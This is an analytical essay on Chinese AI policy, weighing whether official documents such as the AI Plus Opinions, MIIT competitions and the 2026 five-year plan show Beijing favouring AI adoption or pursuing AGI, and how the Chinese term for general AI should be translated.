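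Judgments about whether China can meet the targets vary widely, partly because people interpret the targets differently. Sheehan calls them borderline impossible. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, calls them lofty and adds a goal of ubiquitous deployment by 2035, for which the Opinions give no figure. China Electronics News (2025), a Chinese trade paper, presents the 70% as an optimistic estimate, although the State Council wrote it as a goal. According to Synced, 90% by 2030 would follow naturally from 70% by 2027. Manufacturers could meet much of the target just by putting AI into phones people were going to buy anyway if everyone with an AI phone counts, but 70% by 2027 looks unattainable if only firms that have reorganised their work around agents count.

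Another weakness of Synced's argument is that it relies on a trend from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which the capabilities of agents double about every seven months. Even if agents keep improving, a lack of money, trained staff or trust can delay their adoption in places such as county hospitals.

Sheehan concludes that targets like these matter more as signals to officials than as measurements. This seems right. The targets therefore show what kind of effort the State Council wants officials to make, but they give little indication of how much AI it expects the economy to absorb by 2030, and none of how capable it expects that AI to be.

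### The passages on the frontier

Application and frontier research often appear within the same task, sometimes within the same sentence.

| Subject | Wording that favours application | Wording that reaches for the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | New ways to use models; a better experience for users | Basic theory; several technical paths; new underlying architectures |
| **Computing power** | Cheap, easy-to-use cloud computing for all; a better match of supply and demand | Breakthroughs in AI chips; ultra-large computing clusters |
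| **Science** | "From 1 to N": turning results into products | "From zero to one": major discoveries made with AI |
| **People** | AI education at every level; training in AI skills | New ways to develop leading talents; freedom to explore AI's "uncharted territories" |
| **Numerical targets** | Over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 | None |

Some of the right-hand column is less ambitious than it sounds. The State Council uses "from zero to one" to describe scientific discoveries made with AI, not breakthroughs in AI itself. A government could want AI to find new drugs and materials without wanting AGI. Sheehan says many of the people he most respects in this area consider science the most promising use of AI, and he thinks the leadership probably agrees, because the document lists science first among the six fields.

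The task on models is the document's most direct support for frontier research. Most leading models today are variants of one design, the transformer, and developers have improved them largely by using more compute. By backing several technical paths and new architectures, the State Council is hedging against the possibility that this approach stops producing gains, or that China cannot afford it. It also calls for more efficient ways to train and run models. This research could help someone pursuing AGI by an unconventional route or a company that wants a cheaper chatbot, and the State Council does not say what the research is ultimately for.

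Ultra-large clusters are harder to explain by a focus on applications alone. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips working closely together, while a hospital or factory can run a finished model on far fewer. But a company serving millions of users also needs large data centres. In the same task, the State Council asks officials to link computing centres into a national network and make computing power cheap and accessible, which would tend to spread chips among many users.

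Chips get only half a sentence in the Opinions, less than one would expect under the constraint reading. The State Council mentions neither foreign export controls nor self-reliance. According to the Jamestown Foundation article, Xi asked the Politburo in April 2025 for AI hardware and software that would be "autonomous and controllable". The Opinions, issued four months later, use the blander phrase "security and controllability". The omissions and milder wording are weak evidence against the constraint reading, because a document about adoption is an odd place to complain about chip supply, and the leadership could do so elsewhere.

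The Chinese text never uses *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the term for both AGI and general-purpose AI. It also doesn't use *tongyong* ("general") in any other phrase, or *qianyan*, the usual word for "frontier". "Large model", the ordinary Chinese term for systems like ChatGPT, appears only once, in the passage on science. But the drafters were not avoiding a forbidden word, since the draft five-year plan mentions AGI, as Xinhua reported, and Chongqing's plan uses the term freely.

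### Sheehan's and Johnson's readings

Sheehan reads the Opinions as a sign that China is putting applications first. He sees them as a plan to use roughly today's AI to reach the Party's economic, social and political goals. He also quotes a Chinese security scholar who wrote on WeChat, China's main messaging app, that the next stage of generative AI was "application scenarios" and not AGI.

The document supports his observation that frontier development gets little attention. Only one of its 25 numbered items (17 in the six fields and eight in the supporting tasks) is mainly about improving models. That item has four sentences, one of which is largely about new uses and a smoother user experience. Passages elsewhere on chips, giant clusters and uncharted territories add a few clauses about frontier development.

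His further claim that the leadership is directing scarce resources towards applications goes beyond the document's wording. The document supports this claim best for bureaucratic effort, since the State Council tells every province and ministry to promote AI use. It is ambiguous about chips, because the State Council asks for both ultra-large clusters and widely shared computing power without specifying the balance between them. He also expected this to be the Party's largest AI mobilisation, a forecast that only figures for money and chips could confirm.

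Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He sees the Opinions as part of a continuous policy towards AGI that he traces to 2017. He argues that their emphasis on smart terminals and agents shows that Beijing considers frontier models central to changing the economy. In his view, the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark" by making agents and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) the basis of an intelligent economy. He adds that the Opinions tie the development of frontier models to the 2027, 2030 and 2035 milestones.

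The document's wording supports Johnson less than it first appears to. Its dated goals cover integration, penetration, industrial growth, governance and cooperation, but set no standard for frontier models. Its list of smart terminals includes home devices and wearables, whose widespread use would not be evidence of AGI. Johnson also writes that the State Council urged firms to build AI-native enterprises whose operating logic is rooted in "general intelligence". The Chinese phrase, *jiyu rengong zhineng*, means only "based on artificial intelligence". Johnson added the word "general", which matters because his argument concerns whether Beijing is pursuing general intelligence.

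Agents are his best evidence among the targets. An agent that can handle an unfamiliar job from start to finish needs a strong general-purpose model, so a government that wants agents everywhere has a reason to want better models. But companies can also sell agents that only book appointments or answer routine complaints, and the State Council sets no minimum ability. If these count as "applied AGI", the phrase means little more than general-purpose AI in use, and Sheehan could accept it without changing his mind about Beijing's priorities.

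Johnson could have better supported his view that deployment and research reinforce each other with a passage he does not cite. In science and technology, the State Council wants new research to support applications and demand for applications to lead to new breakthroughs, although the sentence is about combining AI with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G. The task on talent also mentions "uncharted territories", which may echo a 2018 speech by Xi that Johnson quotes. Xi used the same Chinese word, *wurenqu*, when he urged scientists to venture into the unexplored frontier of AI. The Opinions use it without the word "frontier", in a passage about giving young researchers more freedom.

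The wording therefore fits Sheehan's reading better than Johnson's, but it does not refute the dual-track view in general. The government wants progress on models and chips and, in a document about adoption, describes that progress as support for adoption. It is unclear from the text why AGI is missing. The NDRC's drafters may have thought it irrelevant or too distant, or may have been saving it for the five-year plan. The leadership may also have changed its mind between the two documents, or the omission may be concealment.

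The State Council asked for both ultra-large computing clusters and cheap computing power for everyone. It did not say whether labs training frontier models or hospitals and factories should get priority when chips run short.

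## Where official documents mention general AI

The AI Plus Opinions never mention general AI, but Chinese officials have written about it elsewhere since at least 2017. Their term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AGI or AI with many uses, so whether Beijing has adopted AGI as a goal depends partly on how the term is translated.

### Two meanings of one term

The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* combines *tongyong*, meaning general, common or all-purpose, with *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. Heide (2023), in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, gives three English translations: "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Translators choose between them according to context. The choice matters because AGI is a level of ability, whereas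 "general-purpose" only describes a range of uses. A chatbot that drafts letters, translates and writes code is general-purpose AI even if a competent person does all three better.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science and technology at CSET, consider the dispute a distraction. In an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, they trace the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, to Pei Wang, who proposed it for the same concept as "AGI", the term his colleague, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, popularised in the early 2000s. They add that in the thousands of Chinese AI documents their team has studied, writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

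Johanna Costigan, who writes about Chinese technology, disagrees. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford project's collection of expert comments on the new five-year plan, she translates the term as "general-purpose AI" and contrasts it with American definitions of AGI, which emphasise humanlike intelligence.

Hannas and Chang are persuasive about where the term came from, and probably about how scientists use it. But the planners who later took up Wang's phrase did not have to use his definition. The surrounding text is often a better guide to what they meant. If officials describe general AI as something companies already make, or expect it within two years, they can hardly mean AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. If they compare it with human cognition, they probably do mean that. Some of the most important official passages contain neither clue.

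### A research topic in the 2017 plan

The State Council used the term in its national AI plan of July 2017, in a box that lists basic theories for scientists to study. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates the phrase as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". Johnson's article for the Jamestown Foundation has "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", which is closer to the Chinese. The phrase is the last topic under big data, one of eight headings in the box, and follows natural language understanding and decision-making with incomplete information. Elsewhere in the box, DigiChina also uses "common" to describe the computing methods behind swarm intelligence, in which many simple systems work together, and there the word clearly does not refer to AGI.

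The plan's dated goals do not mention general AI. By 2020, the State Council wanted China to be in step with the most advanced countries. By 2025, it wanted major breakthroughs in basic theory, including AI that could learn autonomously, and by 2030 it wanted China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation. It set numerical targets only for the size of the industry, with the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

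In a passage on research, the 2017 plan calls for "blended" intelligence whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". This line is better evidence of an AGI goal than the plan's box on basic theories, but it concerns people and machines working together and gives no date.

The argument about the 2017 wording resurfaced in March 2026, when a contributor to the forum LessWrong posted *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026). A commenter replied that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and linked to an article whose title says the 2017 plan did not include a goal of building AGI. The poster replied that this "certainly changes things". In *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), the China consultancy Sinolytics similarly traces discussion of AGI in Chinese policy back to the 2017 plan but says that, as of July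 2025, China had not officially made AGI a national goal.

The denial seems right because the State Council listed general AI as one of dozens of research subjects and set no goal of achieving it.

### The Politburo's sentence in April 2023

The Party's Politburo met on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The official summary of the meeting called for attention to the development of general AI, for an "innovation ecosystem" around it, and for precautions against its risks. According to Heide, no earlier summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted general AI.

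The Politburo meeting was about the economy. Irene translates the whole paragraph that mentions general AI in Irene and Westgarth's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*. The paragraph begins with the need for a modern industrial system, then calls for more charging stations, energy storage and better power grids to support electric vehicles. General AI comes up in the next sentence. That context suggests the Politburo saw it more as a promising industry than as an invention that would begin a new era. Still, several English-language writers translated the term as AGI at the time, including Pan in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence*.

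Lower-ranking officials had used the term earlier, evidently not always in the same sense. Irene mentions a 2019 article in the prosecutors' newspaper, Procuratorate Daily, on how to assign criminal responsibility for the acts of "AGI robots". There would be little reason to ask this about robots that were only versatile appliances. Irene also mentions an "AGI Innovation Park" that Beijing's city government began funding in 2021, where the term may have meant little more than advanced AI.

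The Party usually follows a brief announcement with explanations in its newspapers. According to the Skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate, an opinion article in People's Daily referred to the Politburo's sentence a couple of months after the meeting and explained the difference between specialised and general-purpose AI. The Skeptic says the article described general-purpose AI as a system that can do many tasks and is still in its "early stages". This suggests the article did not mean AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, because "early stages" implies that the technology already existed in 2023.

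ChinaTalk's Believer replies that the whole world was talking about AGI that spring, so the Politburo must at least have discussed human-level AI before putting the term in its readout. This is plausible, but the members could have discussed human-level AI without endorsing it. A better reason for doubt is that another official newspaper explained the term differently. Heide reports that Economic Daily quoted the Politburo's sentence and defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A chatbot of 2023 could do many tasks but had very little autonomy, so this definition describes something more advanced than the AI in the People's Daily article. It too does not compare the system with a person.

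### MIIT's twelve tasks

Four months after the Politburo meeting, MIIT included general AI in a competition for "future industries", alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. MIIT announced the competition in *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), a notice inviting companies and research institutes to bid for listed tasks. Shortlisted bidders would have up to two years to complete their tasks. The notice specifies no sum, although ChinaTalk calls the competition a funding round. MIIT asked for more money and other support from the local authorities and state-owned groups that recommended bidders.

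The list for general AI has twelve tasks. Four cover chips, computing clusters, datasets and software for controlling risks, four cover large models for language, speech, images and mixed media, and the rest cover uses in manufacturing, public services, science and information security. The targets for 2025 included language models that are advanced by world standards in both Chinese and English, a mixed-media model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and AI tools in use in at least ten manufacturing companies.

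ChinaTalk's Skeptic emphasises one target, for data centres with "just 1,024 GPUs", the processors commonly used for AI. The number is a minimum for one task and does not limit the whole programme, but it was probably close to what MIIT had in mind. MIIT also asked for a cluster with more than 500 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) and, in the task on chips, for a chip capable of at least half a petaflop. A cluster of 1,024 such chips would provide 512 petaflops, just over the minimum. American companies were by then working towards clusters of 100,000 chips, so MIIT is very unlikely to have expected the winners to reach AGI through computing power alone.

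In this document, MIIT almost certainly used "general AI" to mean large models and their uses. The clearest evidence is the task on science, which called for general AI to support every stage of scientific research by 2025. If the ministry had meant AGI, it would have been expecting human-level AI in research laboratories within about two years, and it would presumably have asked for more than a thousand chips.

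MIIT held a similar competition in autumn 2025, after the AI Plus Opinions came out. In MIIT's *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), the main fields are the foundations of the AI industry, "AI + manufacturing", smart products and equipment, and shared supporting technologies. General AI is no longer among them. The ministry may have moved the same kind of work under the newer slogan, but the change suggests that its officials were not particularly attached to the old one.

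### Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai

Beijing's city government responded to the Politburo within weeks, with a set of measures on general AI and a plan for partnerships between companies and public bodies. Much of this addressed shortages. Heide reports that officials called the need for computing power "urgent". They wanted Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre to pool and subsidise it for teams developing large models. They also planned to use capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei, and set up a data partnership with nine founding members.

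The city also wanted research on reasoning, agents and alternative ways of building general AI, as well as more work on "intent alignment". Johnson quotes a line about "exploring new paths toward AGI" through embodied AI, which acts through robots and other machines, and through systems modelled on the brain. These aims suggest that the city wanted more than better chatbots, although the same measures also promote AI in medicine, finance, public administration and self-driving cars.

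Beijing also has the clearest case of a state-backed body using the term in its stronger sense. In 2020 the city government and two national ministries supported the creation of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Johnson describes its task as basic research on "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. The institute's founders plainly had something like AGI in mind, but the officials who signed documents containing its name may not all have shared their expectations.

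In Anhui, an inland province, general AI looks more like a label used to attract business. The province had a general AI action plan for 2023 to 2025, and in December 2023 it co-hosted a national competition in Wuhu, one of its cities, with more than 300 project teams. According to Johnson, winners could obtain financing and publicity, and some that set up in Anhui could receive subsidies worth millions of dollars. Inner Mongolia had held its own general AI competition days earlier, with over 120 companies. Both were contests for innovative applications. ChinaTalk's Skeptic finds the same emphasis on applications in the local plans of Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong, where the details mostly concern healthcare, government services, city management and autonomous driving.

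Shanghai's document is harder to classify. On 17 April 2025 the city invited bids for research on what it called "new-generation general AI". The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) divides the subject into five branches:

- **Embodied intelligence:** robot hands, joints and batteries, and the models that control them.
- **Scientific intelligence:** AI for drug research, new materials and extreme-weather forecasts.
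- **Spatial intelligence:** understanding and generating three-dimensional scenes.
- **Swarm intelligence:** groups of drones, factory machines or software agents that work together.
- **Brain-inspired intelligence:** models that use less energy and do not forget old skills when they learn new ones.

Some of this is basic research that a lab pursuing AGI might well want, such as work on the problem of forgetting, which is an obstacle to building a machine that learns as people do. But the city also writes that general AI has "entered a new stage", which implies that it already exists, and gives the winners two years to finish. The phrase "new-generation general AI" also fits a technology with earlier generations better than one nobody has built yet.

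Local officials have another reason to apply the label broadly. In Sheehan's "call-and-response" system, they want their projects to match the leadership's latest phrase, and after April 2023 that phrase was general AI. Officials could therefore call a robotics firm in Shanghai or a medical software firm in Wuhu a general AI project, even if the firm's work had not changed.

### One clause in the five-year plan

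The five-year plan that the NPC approved in March 2026 mentions general AI in one clause, at the end of a sentence encouraging innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence. In the translation Qian quotes, the state will "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence".

The Chinese phrase, *tansuo tongyong rengong zhineng fazhan lujing*, has no word for "toward". The LessWrong post's version, "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", is more literal than "pathways toward", which suggests a destination that nobody has reached. "Development paths" can apply to an industry that is already growing. The phrase also closely resembles the line in Beijing's 2023 city measures, so the national planners were adopting language that had been in local use for almost three years.

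Most of the plan's other passages on AI are about using it and providing the resources for it. In the next sentence, the planners want general-purpose large models and industry-specific models to develop together, with valuable applications driving their deployment and improvement. Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, lists further measures: government purchases of computing services, cheaper computing for small firms, national collections of training data, and rules for the reasonable use of that data. The planners also want to "explore" ultra-large computing clusters, using the same noncommittal verb as they do for general AI.

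Counts of how often the plan mentions AI differ widely. The safety consultancy Concordia AI refers to "all 30 mentions" in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. Martin Chorzempa, writing in the DigiChina forum, counts 52, up from six in the 2021 plan. Neither explains the method. Concordia may have counted passages and Chorzempa every appearance of the term, but this is a guess. On either count, general AI makes up a very small share of the mentions.

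Concordia's analysts write that the clause's wording, "exploring pathways", implies neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any one route, and they warn that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the connotations of "AGI". They see the plan as largely a continuation of AI Plus, with many phrases almost identical to those of August 2025, and conclude that Beijing is still focused on nearer-term applications. They also point out that the previous five-year plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one is organised around productive use. If so, AGI entered the five-year plan as the plan's emphasis was moving away from research.

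The plan's treatment of safety fits this interpretation. According to AI Safety in China, the planners want monitoring, early warning and emergency response throughout an AI system's life, but the only specific dangers they name are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The plan also refers repeatedly to jobs. These are the concerns of a government that expects ordinary AI to be widely used by 2030. If it expected AGI by then, it would also have reason to worry about losing control of the technology, although it might not say so in a public plan.

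The consultancy Trivium China puts more weight on the clause. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. This is true only if the same six Chinese characters meant something else in 2017, because nobody would call that year's national AI plan inconsequential. Concordia makes a narrower claim, that the term had not appeared in a major national policy document since the Politburo's brief mention in 2023. (Concordia calls that meeting a study session, but it was the regular discussion of the economy.)

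Qian gives the supporting argument for Trivium's claim. She accepts that in 2017 readers could safely take the term to mean general-purpose AI. But in 2026 the planners name general AI in one sentence and general-purpose large models (*tongyong da moxing*) in the next. She concludes that they regard the two as separate tracks and that "general-purpose AI" no longer works as a translation. She also thinks the list of technologies around the clause follows what Chinese scientists had been saying about the route to AGI. For example, she compares the pairing of general-purpose and industry-specific models with an idea that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed in 2024.

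MIIT's 2023 list weakens both parts of this argument. It also uses both terms. Under the heading of general AI, the ministry asks for solutions in which general-purpose large models and industry models develop together. But the list's deadlines and small clusters show that it isn't about AGI, so officials can use the two terms side by side without meaning AGI by either. The ministry also paired the two kinds of model a year before the Zhou statement that Qian cites, so the planners could have taken the idea from their own bureaucracy.

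Qian's reading is still stronger for the five-year plan than it would be for MIIT's list. MIIT treated large models as products within general AI. The planners grouped general AI with technologies that are still largely experimental, and dealt with large models separately. This suggests that they meant something that goes beyond the large models of 2026 and that researchers might reach in several ways. It does not show that they meant human-level AI. "More general AI" might be the closest translation, though no official has offered it.

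Another reason for caution is that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, as Qian notes, or in the premier's 2026 work report, as Costigan notes. The work report covers only the coming year, and Costigan infers that Beijing considers general AI worth pursuing over several years but not urgent. The LessWrong poster conceded the point about translation but argued that a five-year plan matters more than earlier documents because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on its priorities. The poster also expected the clause to commit state resources. Those resources may follow, as they did in Anhui and Shanghai after 2023, but the clause sets no target, and a province can satisfy an instruction to explore by opening an institute.

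Qian warns against measuring China's determination by how often official documents mention AGI. She suggests that the state promotes embodied AI probably because it wants robots to make up for a shrinking workforce.

### Johnson's case for continuity

Johnson's Jamestown Foundation article, published in October 2025, connects most of the earlier documents in a single story. He argues that AGI "steadily moved from implicit objective to explicit policy goal" between 2017 and 2025. His argument has five main premises:

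1. The 2017 plan made general intelligence a core research target.
2. Xi Jinping's speech to the Politburo in October 2018 put that plan into operation and took AGI as its eventual aim.
3. From 2020, local governments turned the aim into institutions, funding and competitions, under central direction.
4. In April 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model, Xi tacitly endorsed AGI as attainable.
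5. In June and August 2025, MIIT and the State Council made AGI part of national industrial strategy.

The first premise depends on two phrases from the 2017 plan: the research topic in the box on basic theories, and a request for machine learning with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on examples that were not in the training data, and engineers want it even in a program that only recognises road signs. Johnson treats the second phrase as evidence of a plan for "generalizable intelligence", which is different. He also contradicts himself, quoting the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* from the 2017 plan and later writing that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term.

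On the second premise, Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018. He infers the ambition to build it from Xi's calls for original theory, cooperation between disciplines and control of core technologies. But Xi could have asked for the same things in quantum computing or aircraft engines, and by this standard almost any speech on AI research would presuppose AGI.

The third premise is much better supported, because local governments did adopt general AI as a label, and Beijing and Shanghai backed some research that could lead towards AGI. The claim that they were carrying out a central aim is weaker. Beijing's institute dates from 2020, three years before the Politburo used the term, so in that case the city may have acted before the central government. Qian describes the movement as mostly bottom-up, with scientists presenting their AGI research in whatever language the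 state currently favours. Central influence is more plausible after April 2023, but by then much of what local officials promoted under the label was ordinary applied AI.

The official headline on Xi's April 2025 session includes the instruction to "highlight application-oriented approaches" (CSIS's translation), which counts against the fourth premise. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on that session, was struck by how consistent the readout was with the Party's earlier messages on AI, whereas Johnson's argument depends on it marking a change. A tacit endorsement is also weak evidence that AGI had become an explicit goal.

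For the fifth premise, Johnson relies partly on a June 2025 meeting at which MIIT called for coordinated planning of "general large models and industry-specific large models". He takes this to mean that AGI had entered industrial strategy. But if Qian is right that planners distinguish general AI from general-purpose large models, the meeting is not evidence about AGI. The other document, the AI Plus Opinions, does not use the term.

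By March 2026, five months after Johnson's article, a five-year plan had named general AI. If Qian is at least partly right, the term refers to something beyond existing large models. This is the best evidence for Johnson's conclusion, and it fits a dual-track policy better than the omission of general AI from the AI Plus Opinions did. But Beijing had still committed only to exploring the subject.

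The continuity since 2017 is easier to see in the industry targets. The State Council's plan that year aimed for AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. At the March 2026 NPC meeting, the head of the NDRC cited a projection of the same figure for 2030, according to AI Safety in China.

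## What leaders, officials and scientists say

The official documents do not clearly define "general AI", so analysts also study what senior people in China say about it. Speeches and interviews are easier to interpret when the reader knows who the audience was and what the speaker stood to gain. Chinese leaders talk mostly about using AI and relying less on foreign technology. Several scientists who advise them also talk about AGI, and some believe that spreading AI through factories and homes is one way to reach AGI.

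### Xi at two Politburo study sessions

Xi Jinping chaired Politburo study sessions on AI on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. At these meetings, which last about two hours, an expert usually lectures the Party's leaders, and Xi then gives his own instructions. ChinaTalk reports that Party staff choose the expert and shape the lecture to fit the leader's priorities, with up to three rehearsals. State media then publish a summary, or readout. The introduction to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), a translation of the first readout, cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who lists sending signals to lower officials among the purposes of such sessions. The readouts are therefore better evidence of what Xi wanted officials to do than of what he privately expected.

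The second readout is Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi's requests at the two sessions compare as follows:

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic research** | Scientists should enter the "no man's land" at the frontier and make disruptive breakthroughs | China needs breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to win superiority in AI |
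| **Core technology** | China should hold the critical technologies in its own hands | China should master high-end chips and basic software |
| **Application** | AI should spread through industry, schools, clinics, elder care, policing and government | AI development should be "strongly oriented toward applications" |
| **Risk** | Officials should analyse and prevent potential risks | The risks are "unprecedented" and call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
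| **Lecturer** | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |

In 2018, Xi also wanted research and industrial application to "mutually support each other". This is close to the dual-track reading, although he was talking about AI in general, not AGI. In 2025 he again asked for research and industry to be closely integrated, but this time application was in the headline, next to self-reliance. According to ChinaTalk, this emphasis suggests spreading existing technology more than creating new technology. Xi's request for breakthroughs in basic theory doesn't fit that interpretation very well.

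The specialists in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* disagreed about the 2025 session. Kristy Loke concluded that Beijing believes it can win through adoption, without a race to AGI. She thinks this explains why, after ChatGPT appeared, the government worked on access to data and computing power across the country instead of giving key resources to a few chosen AGI companies. Paul Triolo, whose account is closer to the constraint reading, emphasised the passage on chips, which he saw as a direct response to American export controls and to the leadership's fear of falling behind.

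Johanna Costigan thought policymakers tacitly supported AGI as long as it was useful and reasonably safe. She based this partly on Xi's call for a "paradigm shift", a phrase American AI executives also use. But Xi meant a shift in scientific research, driven by AI, so the phrase is weak evidence that he wanted a new kind of AI.

Helen Toner noticed that the readout did not mention generative AI, large language models, agents or AGI, and concluded that these subjects did not seem to interest the Politburo especially. Other researchers at CSET, where she works, wrote that spring in a report on Wuhan that companies, institutes and China's national government shared the goal of AGI. The omission of AGI from the readout is weak evidence either way. Xi surely knew about language models, since he spoke three months after DeepSeek's model made headlines around the world, yet the readout did not mention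 them. The drafters could have left out AGI for the same reason.

At a later study session, on 30 January 2026, Xi said that companies must lead breakthroughs in future industries, according to CSIS. This makes it harder to infer the state's aims from its speeches, because if companies lead frontier research and some of their founders want AGI, Beijing could benefit from their attempt without adopting the goal itself.

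### What the two lecturers think

Party staff choose lecturers to suit Xi, so the lecturers' opinions may hint at his. Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which ChinaTalk describes as associated with the military. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on technical defences against the security risks of AGI. The subject only makes sense if researchers might one day progress from "weak" AI, which handles particular tasks, to "strong" AI, which matches or surpasses human abilities in general.

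Gao wrote for Party readers in February 2025, two months before the second session, in a People's Daily series explaining Xi's ideas. In *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, he described AI as a typical general-purpose technology and an engine of growth, and gave faster diagnosis, personalised lessons and smoother traffic as examples of its benefits. He also called it the "strategic high ground" in competition between great powers. As the head of a large laboratory, he has an obvious interest in persuading officials of that. Although he had studied the dangers of AGI, he made his case to them largely with everyday uses such as medical diagnosis and traffic management.

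Analysts disagree about what the choice of Zheng Nanning as the Politburo's 2025 lecturer shows. Toner regards him as an old-school researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, and takes his selection as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newest AI. Qian considers his lecture the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence among top leaders. By her account, he thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense, act on and adjust to its physical and social surroundings. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, he also described systems that break a goal into tasks, act, and use the results to improve their own behaviour.

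Zheng's published views support Qian's description of him. According to ChinaTalk, he has said since at least 2016 that the field faces three challenges: getting machines to learn without teachers, to understand the world as people do, and to have self-awareness and emotions. The third challenge goes well beyond factory automation. But nobody has published his lecture, and he has other qualifications that would appeal to the Party, including work on industrial robots and long service on state research programmes. He has also argued for pursuing basic research and applications together, or "grabbing with both hands". That matches what Xi told the Politburo, and either man could hold this view without expecting AGI soon.

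### Three messages for Davos

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. According to *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025), he was answering questions from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder. Ding said that a driver who can't control the brakes can't confidently press the accelerator. Geopolitechs reports him as saying that China would not blindly follow trends or join unrestrained international competition. According to an official account from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai (2025), he also described disorderly competition between countries as a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people neglect. He called for the United Nations to take the central role in making rules, according to the same account.

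Ding may have meant what he said, but his remarks fit every reading of Beijing's priorities. A country that is behind in chips benefits if the country in the lead slows down, and a government hiding an AGI programme would also tell foreign executives that it wasn't racing.

Officials also use similar language about waste within China. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Zhang Kailin of the NDRC had promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI. Zhang was referring to Chinese provinces copying each other's projects, not to a race to AGI.

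A year after Ding's visit, Davos held a panel on AI Plus, with a moderator from the state broadcaster CGTN. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* has the transcript. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, told the audience that the AI Plus Opinions do not mention AGI or chips. He said the government knows both are important but puts more emphasis on diffusion. He was right about AGI, but the State Council does ask for breakthroughs in chips. His summary clearly states the application-first reading, but he was presenting the policy to foreign investors and did not say what the government would do with more chips.

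The moderator then asked Zhang Yutong, president of the AI developer Moonshot, about a policy that stresses diffusion and does not mention AGI. Zhang talked about the size of China's manufacturing and retail markets. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, then said that people tend to imagine one big system and call it AGI, while real customers use many models for different purposes. He sells cloud services to those customers. Later Zhang said that Moonshot had known from the start that it lacked "the luxury to just scale up the compute". The constraint reading would explain a Chinese company's choices in the same way.

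Earlier that month, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, had given a keynote at a Beijing summit called AGI-Next, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Moonshot thus appeared at an AGI event for researchers in Beijing and discussed productivity with investors in Switzerland. Chan sees a general gap between technology leaders, who discuss AGI openly, and policymakers, who seem uninterested in a race to it. Part of this gap may exist because the two groups address different audiences.

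### When Chinese experts expect AGI

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a large survey of Chinese opinion on AGI, with 1,032 valid responses collected from May to July 2021, before ChatGPT was released. About 29% of respondents were AI scholars or worked in AI development, 27% were from other natural sciences, and most of the rest worked outside research. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Kang Sun used "strong AI" to mean AI that can do everything people can, or more.

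Most respondents thought that strong AI was possible, including over 76% of those in AI. The most popular date for its arrival was 2050, followed by "after 2120". About 77% thought that people should develop it, although 68% thought it would threaten human existence.

The survey included 63 people with honours from leading Chinese AI and computing bodies, who are probably closer to the scientists whom officials consult. About 81% of this group thought strong AI was achievable and 72% considered it an existential risk. Only about 5%, or three people, expected AI to reach human level by 2030.

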